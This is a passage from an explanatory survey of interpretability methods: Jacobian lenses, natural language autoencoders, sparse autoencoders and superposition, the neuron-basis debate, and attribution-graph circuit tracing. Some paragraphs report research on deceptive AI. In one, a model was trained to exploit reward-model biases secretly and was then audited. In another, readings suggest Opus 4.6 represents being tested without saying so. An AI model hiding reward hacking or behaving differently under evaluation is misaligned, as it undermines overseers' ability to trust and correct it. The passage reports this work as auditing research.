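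In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers. Suppressing the directions the lens identifies left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses at least some of what the lens reads. A probe alone can't provide such evidence. But each direction stands for a single token, so the basic lens misses concepts that take several tokens, and it can't express most of the model's features. Its readings were also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

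Outside replications have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, whose comments Anthropic published, reproduced some of the findings on an openly available model. *JLence*, one person's reproduction on smaller models, found "Paris" several layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. In *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at nearly every layer of two small models, though that test averaged over far fewer texts than Anthropic used.

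The noise in early layers came partly from the lens itself. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the rates pass backwards through normalisation and activation functions, so that fewer errors accumulate. Given "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the new version shows "basketball" at layer 4, whereas the original shows it only at layer 20. On nearly all the models tested, removing the directions the new version finds for unstated intermediate answers also reduced accuracy more than removing those the original finds. The new version's output was no clearer on the smallest models.

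Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined this change with a second one, which deals with positions in the text that contribute very noisy rates to the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activity into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each Jacobian. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The lens still uses a single table per layer, and in their tests it found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though they describe the work as preliminary. Because the layer at which a concept seems to appear depends on the lens, failing to read a layer with one lens is only weak evidence that the layer contains nothing readable.

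### Turning activity into sentences

A list of single words is a crude description, and natural language autoencoders replace it with whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activity h from one layer at one position and writes a text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training minimises

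L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activity and ‖ ‖² means the sum of squared differences. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, so the error grows.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser chooses separate words, which gradients can't pass through directly, so it learns by reinforcement, which makes texts that lead to smaller errors more likely. Nobody has to say what the activity means, which is the main difference from a probe.

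The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on texts by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. For each text, Opus had read a passage and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. They acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases.

The fraction of variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 if it rebuilds the activity perfectly. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so a substantial part of the activity was still missing from the texts.

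The two copies could develop a private code, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the texts mean what they appear to mean. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the texts' ordinary meaning.

They also tested the texts in five settings where they knew what the activity should encode. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

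Editing the verbaliser's text can change what the model does. Opus 4.6 had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and the verbaliser's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

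Another use was to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. Texts for Opus 4.6 referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's own output never mentioned it. Only two of 50 real coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These patterns support the readings, but nobody can check directly what the model represented in any single case.

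### When the text is wrong

The verbaliser often produces false claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

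The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The objective does not penalise a false detail if the text as a whole still leads to the right activity. A wrong Korean source may still help the reconstructor, because it conveys that the passage is about Korean history.

The researchers found these errors by comparing the texts with the original passages. They can't check claims about the model's internal processing this way, such as that it suspects a test or has settled on an answer. Fluent wording doesn't make those claims more reliable than the ones about Korean sources, so the researchers recommend using the texts to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the texts suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The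 researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers in the original language.

The problem that Hewitt and Liang raised is also much larger here, because a probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random tags, and a verbaliser is an entire language model with knowledge of its own. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and taught it to exploit those biases secretly. Automated auditors equipped with the autoencoder could identify the hidden cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, and some of the verbaliser's texts named the study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents. The autoencoder is useful for an audit, but the experiment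 leaves open whether the study's name came from the recorded activity or from the verbaliser itself.

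## Are neurons or learned directions the units of a representation?

A probe or a lens reads a layer as a whole. To explain how the layer works, researchers also have to divide its activity into parts that each mean something. The obvious parts are the individual hidden units, or neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues could say what several units in their family-tree network encoded, but this approach often failed in larger networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

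Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons with a single meaning monosemantic. If most neurons are polysemantic, a list of them explains little, because knowing that one is active doesn't reveal which of its meanings applies.

### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, points out. The network could represent more if each concept were a direction in a layer's activity, spread over many neurons, and the directions could overlap slightly.

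A large layer has room for many such directions. Two random directions among 4,096 units typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps add up to an error of about √100/64, or 0.16, in reading a feature whose strength is 1. With 4,096 active features, the error would be as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

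A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The rotated hidden layer for the four living things had no more features than units, but its units still mixed several distinctions because the features did not line up with them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists misalignment as one of three ways this can happen. In another, a network represents things by combining parts. Ten neurons for shapes and ten for colours can represent 100 coloured shapes, and each neuron will respond to ten of them.

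### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues investigated when training produces superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their main toy model is a shallow network with labelled inputs and outputs. It has to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a smaller hidden layer of linear units:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x contains the features, and each column of W is the direction that one feature has in the hidden layer. The output layer uses the same weights in reverse, and b contains one adjustable constant per output. The loss is

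L = average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with a probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With two hidden units and five features of decreasing importance, the network represented more features as sparsity increased. When no feature was ever switched off, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

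A simplified version with features that are either 0 or 1 shows how the pentagon works. Suppose the features record whether a text mentions chess, knitting, tax, opera or volcanoes, and their directions lie in this order around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If each direction has a length of 1.20 and every b is −0.45, a single active feature gives an output of

ReLU(1.45 × cos θ − 0.45)

where θ is the angle between that feature's direction and the output's own. The output is 1 for the feature itself, and 0 for its neighbours, because cos 72° is 0.31. It is also 0 for the remaining two, because their negative sums become zero. Without the ReLU at the output, this separation would be impossible.

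| Text mentions | chess | knitting | tax | opera | volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess and knitting | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess and tax | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a text about chess and tax, the network detects neither topic and gives a partial signal for knitting, whose direction lies between theirs. The pentagon is better when such collisions are rare than the alternative of representing two topics perfectly and always guessing the average for the other three. If each topic appears independently in one text out of ten, the expected squared error is 0.11 for the pentagon and 0.27 for the alternative. If each appears in half the texts, the errors are 1.51 and 0.75.

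Both hidden units in the pentagon are polysemantic. The first has an activity of 1.20 for chess, 0.37 for knitting and volcanoes, and −0.97 for tax and opera. But these units are linear, so rotating the pentagon would change their responses without affecting the output. Elhage and colleagues also studied a version with ReLU hidden units, where single neurons do matter. Neurons in that version also became more polysemantic as the features became sparser.

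The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the hidden units. Because the researchers built sparse features into the toy model, this result does not show that a large trained network also consists of sparse features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store its features in superposition, one way to recover them is to train a second network on the layer's recorded activity. A sparse autoencoder turns the activity h into a longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero, and then rebuilds h from it:

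f = ReLU(W_enc(h − c) + b)

ĥ = W_dec f + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, and the matching entry of f is its strength. The list c is a fixed starting point, roughly the average activity. Training minimises

L = average of (‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, adds a penalty for every active direction, scaled by λ. The learned directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

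Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five directions of the pentagon, with c = 0, and receives the activity (1, 0), which points in the direction for chess. It can rebuild this activity exactly with a strength of 1 for chess, or with a strength of 1.62 for each of knitting and volcanoes, whose vertical parts cancel. Since both reconstructions are exact, only the sparsity term distinguishes them. With λ = 0.1, that term is 0.1 for chess alone and 0.32 for knitting and volcanoes together.

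The sparsity term also pushes strengths below their correct values. With a strength of 0.95 for chess, the total loss is 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.1 for the correct strength of 1. Some later designs avoid this bias by keeping a fixed number of the strongest directions instead of penalizing the strength of each one.

Training can also combine two topics into one feature, and this side effect is harder to remove. A text about chess and knitting produces the activity (1.31, 0.95). The autoencoder can rebuild this activity from the chess and knitting directions with a strength of 1 each, which gives a sparsity penalty of 0.2. If it has a sixth direction halfway between the two, it can rebuild the same activity with a single strength of 1.62 and a penalty of 0.16. When such texts are common enough, training can therefore produce a "chess and knitting" feature, even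 though the original network stores the two topics separately. The features depend partly on how many directions researchers allow and on how they define sparsity.

### What autoencoders found in language models

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 learned directions, including separate ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A person scored samples of neurons and directions, without knowing which was which, on how well a simple explanation fitted them. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for directions.

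In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers raised this direction's activation far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This experiment is better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that later layers respond to the direction.

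Autoencoders work on image networks too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into more specific features. They also revealed detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover.

### The case against autoencoders

An autoencoder never rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly, and the missing part can matter a great deal. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing the original activity with the rebuilt version at a single layer. The language model usually became about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was easy to miss because papers tended to report the change in loss on an ordinary scale, which doesn't show that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training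 than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, mostly agreed but proposed judging autoencoders on both reconstruction and how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that converting losses into computation is difficult, that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders properly, and that they might still be useful.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind then tested whether they were. In March 2025, it reported an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the layer's activity was almost perfect. A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team reduced its work on autoencoders as a result. *A Pragmatic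 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to developing methods that solve specific safety problems.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a post on Stanford linguist Chris Potts's blog, cites a similar finding that autoencoders failed to match even simple methods on AxBench. AxBench tests how well methods detect concepts and steer a model's output.

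Kenny Peng and colleagues partly defended autoencoders in 2025, arguing that they are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. DeepMind's comparison is therefore evidence against autoencoders as detectors, but it is weaker evidence about their value for exploring a model.

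In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. This problem also affects exploration. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. In tests, features that autoencoders found in untrained transformers scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers.

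An autoencoder might find a clear "volcano" feature in a network that has learned nothing about volcanoes because text already has sparse structure. Any particular word is absent from most passages, and a random layer largely preserves this structure. Random layers might also create or amplify superposition. Some features from trained models clearly come from learned computation, but we can't tell how many from a high average score.

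Even when features reflect learning, they may not be the only reasonable way to divide up the network's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several known failures of autoencoders. Some directions never become active, while others duplicate one another. A broad feature may split into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, or a narrow feature may take over some of the cases that a broad one should cover. Training again from different random weights can also produce different features, which is a serious weakness if the features are supposed to be the network's own units.

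### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire proposed as a working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that much of this untangling had been unnecessary. The proposal attracted particular attention because Cammarata had helped publish the original examples from InceptionV1.

The essay reinterprets those examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape that cat faces and cars share. Another famous example was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If this had been superposition, later neurons should have used that combination of dog neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no second published circuit with the required structure.

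In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The essay also reports a new experiment in which Cammarata trained versions of the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. These versions had the same number of neurons and the same training data, but 99–100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret.

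Cammarata then varied the size of the improved network by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller networks represented broader categories, not combinations of unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds. This directly challenges the idea that networks respond to a lack of space by storing unrelated features together. But the result concerns image classifiers, and a language model has to store far more facts.

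For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in the MLP layers, which sit between the attention steps. In many current models, a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole, counts the two separately, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

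In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure how much networks have improved. According to the essay, the exact share depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activity counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

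### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

In Cammarata's account, many neurons that still look polysemantic result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern, then extends to a related one, and then to something related to that.

The clearest example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combines a pair of letters with an unrelated phrase, but its training history shows that the two are connected through "diy".

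The distinction matters because superposition would make the grouping of features in a neuron almost arbitrary. A network could store many pairs of unrelated features together equally well, so we could learn nothing about the features from how they were paired. If the neuron instead developed in small steps, its meanings are evidence of what the network learned, and following it through training recovers information that is difficult to see in the final weights.

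However, explaining how two meanings came to share a neuron does not explain how the network uses them. Later layers may still need other neurons to tell the letters from the phrase. There is also a risk of finding spurious explanations, because one can connect almost any two things through a third. A convincing test would mix real chains with chains that join randomly chosen meanings, and have people judge them without knowing which are which.

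### How others responded

*Media Monitor* gives some of the responses to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the state of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

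Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because a person could know the main function of almost every neuron without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Potts's objection was stronger when the essay appeared than it is now, because researchers have since published more detailed measurements.

### Testing the neurons of language models

Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations could be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders, but a description can use few neurons even if each has several meanings.

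In November 2026, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons on each token increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model's performance depends mostly on strong activity. The paper then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the neuron's strong responses by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though the paper acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

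AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

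Of these tests, simulation provides the best evidence because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. Telling relevant passages from random ones is much easier. A description as vague as "science" might do well at that task and still be wrong about which scientific passages activate the neuron.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 openly available models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Ten words about each of 286,000 neurons would amount to nearly three million words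 for a single token, which helps to explain how most neurons could be readable while the model as a whole is not.

The test also showed that some of the apparent clarity may come from the mixture-of-experts design. In two such models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router sent their expert a narrow range of tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

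Smaller models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated subjects. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons in Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in its family, into subunits with more specific responses. One neuron responded to chemistry, biology and software, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second still received an automated interpretability score of 0.93 before the split, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

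### What a neuron adds

Most of these studies look at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what it contributes. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although its inputs make it seem to mix computing with religion.

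Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This low figure depends on the Jacobian lens, which they used to interpret the contributions and which has difficulty with concepts longer than a single token. They also switched neurons off to study how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each still interpretable.

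In a second post, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for the kind of practical task on which autoencoders had done badly. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the model about as well as trained methods. If failing to match a trained classifier is a reason to doubt that autoencoder features are the right units, it is also a reason to doubt that neurons are. It seems more sensible to conclude that good detectors and good units of explanation can be different.

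### Superposition in the residual stream

The two views may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

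The sizes of Llama-3.1-8B's components support the second argument. The model has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. They all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so their contributions can't all be at right angles to one another. If even a tenth of the neurons contribute something distinct, there are about eleven times as many distinct contributions as dimensions. The network may not need to keep them all apart, though, since many never occur together.

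There is also no activation function acting on each number in the residual stream, so these numbers are less likely than neurons to carry separate meanings. It therefore makes sense to look for learned directions there, even if neurons turn out to be the better units in MLP layers. Neither the evidence that neurons are readable nor the failures of autoencoders trained on the residual stream refute superposition there.

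### What would decide between the two views

For MLP layers, the best test would compare neurons and learned directions on the same activity. Researchers would pick both at random from a layer, along with random directions and features from an untrained copy of the network. They would describe each in the same number of words and use only the descriptions to predict activity on new text. They would then replace the model's real activity with the predictions and measure how much performance remained, ideally in terms of the training computation lost, as Bushnaq suggested. The better units would be those whose descriptions preserve more performance for the same total number of words.

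The choice of text could change the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests including nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works only on ordinary text would be little help in anticipating unexpected behaviour. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

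This comparison would identify the more useful units but would not settle whether the network uses superposition. To show that it does, researchers would have to find directions spread over many neurons that represent something none of those neurons represents alone. Removing such a direction should harm the relevant behaviour much more than removing an equal amount of activity in other directions, and later layers should have weights that use it. If careful searches keep failing to find such directions, the case for superposition among neurons will weaken considerably.

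Training language models of different sizes on the same text would be another test. If superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons, neurons in smaller models should group unrelated things, and different random starting weights should produce different groupings. If Cammarata is right, smaller models should have neurons with broader but coherent meanings, as the image classifiers did. People would have to judge the groupings without knowing which model they came from, with random groupings mixed in. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% estimate, which would at least show whether other people agree on what counts as one job.

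## Can a computation be traced through a deep network from input to output?

How a language model arrives at an answer depends on what each of its parts responds to and which parts act on which others. Researchers describe these interactions as circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a compact set of connected parts that drives a specific behaviour.

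Researchers who describe a circuit are claiming that certain parts of the network cause the output, that each part affects the next in a specified way, and that the rest of the network matters little for this behaviour. They can't establish this just by recording activity, because two units may be active together without either affecting the other. They therefore change the activity of some part and observe what happens to the output.

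### Removing parts and swapping their activity

The simplest such test is ablation, but the result depends on what replaces the removed activity. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, a hidden unit detects when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. If researchers set this unit to zero, the network is wrong in only one of the four cases, when both inputs are on. If they instead fix the unit at ¼, its average activity over the four cases, it always subtracts 0.5 from the output's total, so a single input no longer exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The network is then wrong in all three cases where at least one input is on.

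Activation patching avoids arbitrary values by copying activity from a run on another input. If only the first input is on, but the hidden unit is given the activity it has when both are on, the output switches off, as expected if the unit carries the information that both inputs are on. Patching can therefore test what a part contributes as well as whether it matters.

To test a whole circuit, researchers can remove the rest of the network and check that the behaviour survives, or remove only the circuit and check that the behaviour fails. The first test can mislead when two of the removed parts cancel each other out, because removing both leaves the output unchanged even though each has a strong effect. If a network does the same job in two places, the second test can mislead because removing either one alone doesn't change the behaviour.

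Testing every connection separately also takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 components in a fixed order can have up to 499,500 connections. Gradients can estimate many effects at once. Yin and colleagues use regression instead of interventions, predicting each component's activity from a small number of earlier ones. On a benchmark with known circuits, this was about as accurate as the best intervention-based methods and took much less computation. The regression finds which components depend on one another, but Yin and colleagues do not claim that it measures the exact causal effect of each connection.

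### Replacing the layers that are hard to follow

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a single answer (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features contributed to the answer and how they affected one another.

The MLP layers are the first obstacle. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own activation function, so its effect on a later feature depends on everything else that reaches those neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. It does this through a wider layer in which only a few features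 are active at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k)

x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. The sum runs over layers k up to and including l. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features, much as in a sparse autoencoder.

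The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with 10 million features and ran the resulting network by itself. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of the test cases. The test used only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

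### From features to a graph

A replacement that matches the original model in only half the cases is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from every other, and the numbers that normalisation divides by, at their values from the original run. The corrected network reproduces the original output exactly, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the corrections make up for any error in the transcoder's predictions.

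After these changes, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's direct effect on another is its strength times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If a "state" feature also contributes 0.3 and an error term contributes −0.1, the total input to the "Texas" feature is 1.4. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and they always add up to the feature's total input.

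Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Dallas" accounts for 1.2/1.6, or 75%, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" accounts for half of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and "Dallas" also supplies 10% of it directly, the total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.475. With the scaled edges in a table A, the influences along all paths are

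B = A + A² + A³ + ···

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on.

The method then removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. They might combine three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Grouping makes the graph readable, but the result then depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

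### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the whole sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features for saying "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas and is closer to a memorised association.

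Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the features for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features stayed mostly unchanged. The two branches are therefore at least partly separate, as in the graph.

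They then ran a prompt about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence in the example because any disruption caused by suppressing features would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had chosen.

These experiments are cruder than the graph. Researchers usually change whole groups of features and set their activity to a negative multiple of its normal value, rather than to zero. They also hold some layers fixed during the change, which guarantees that certain effects within those layers agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

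Addition allows a more detailed check because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The graph identified the right path but did not predict the exact effect of suppressing these features.

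Plotting a feature's activity for every sum also exposed mistakes in the labels. Working only from examples of text, the researchers had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. A complete plot like this isn't possible for a feature about harmful requests.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and each covers only a small fraction of what the model does. In one example, the model activated features for a rhyming word before it began writing the line that would end with that word. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

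Several groups have since built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, an open library now supports small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Outsiders can use it to check individual graphs, but the estimate of a quarter comes from Anthropic's own experience with its models.

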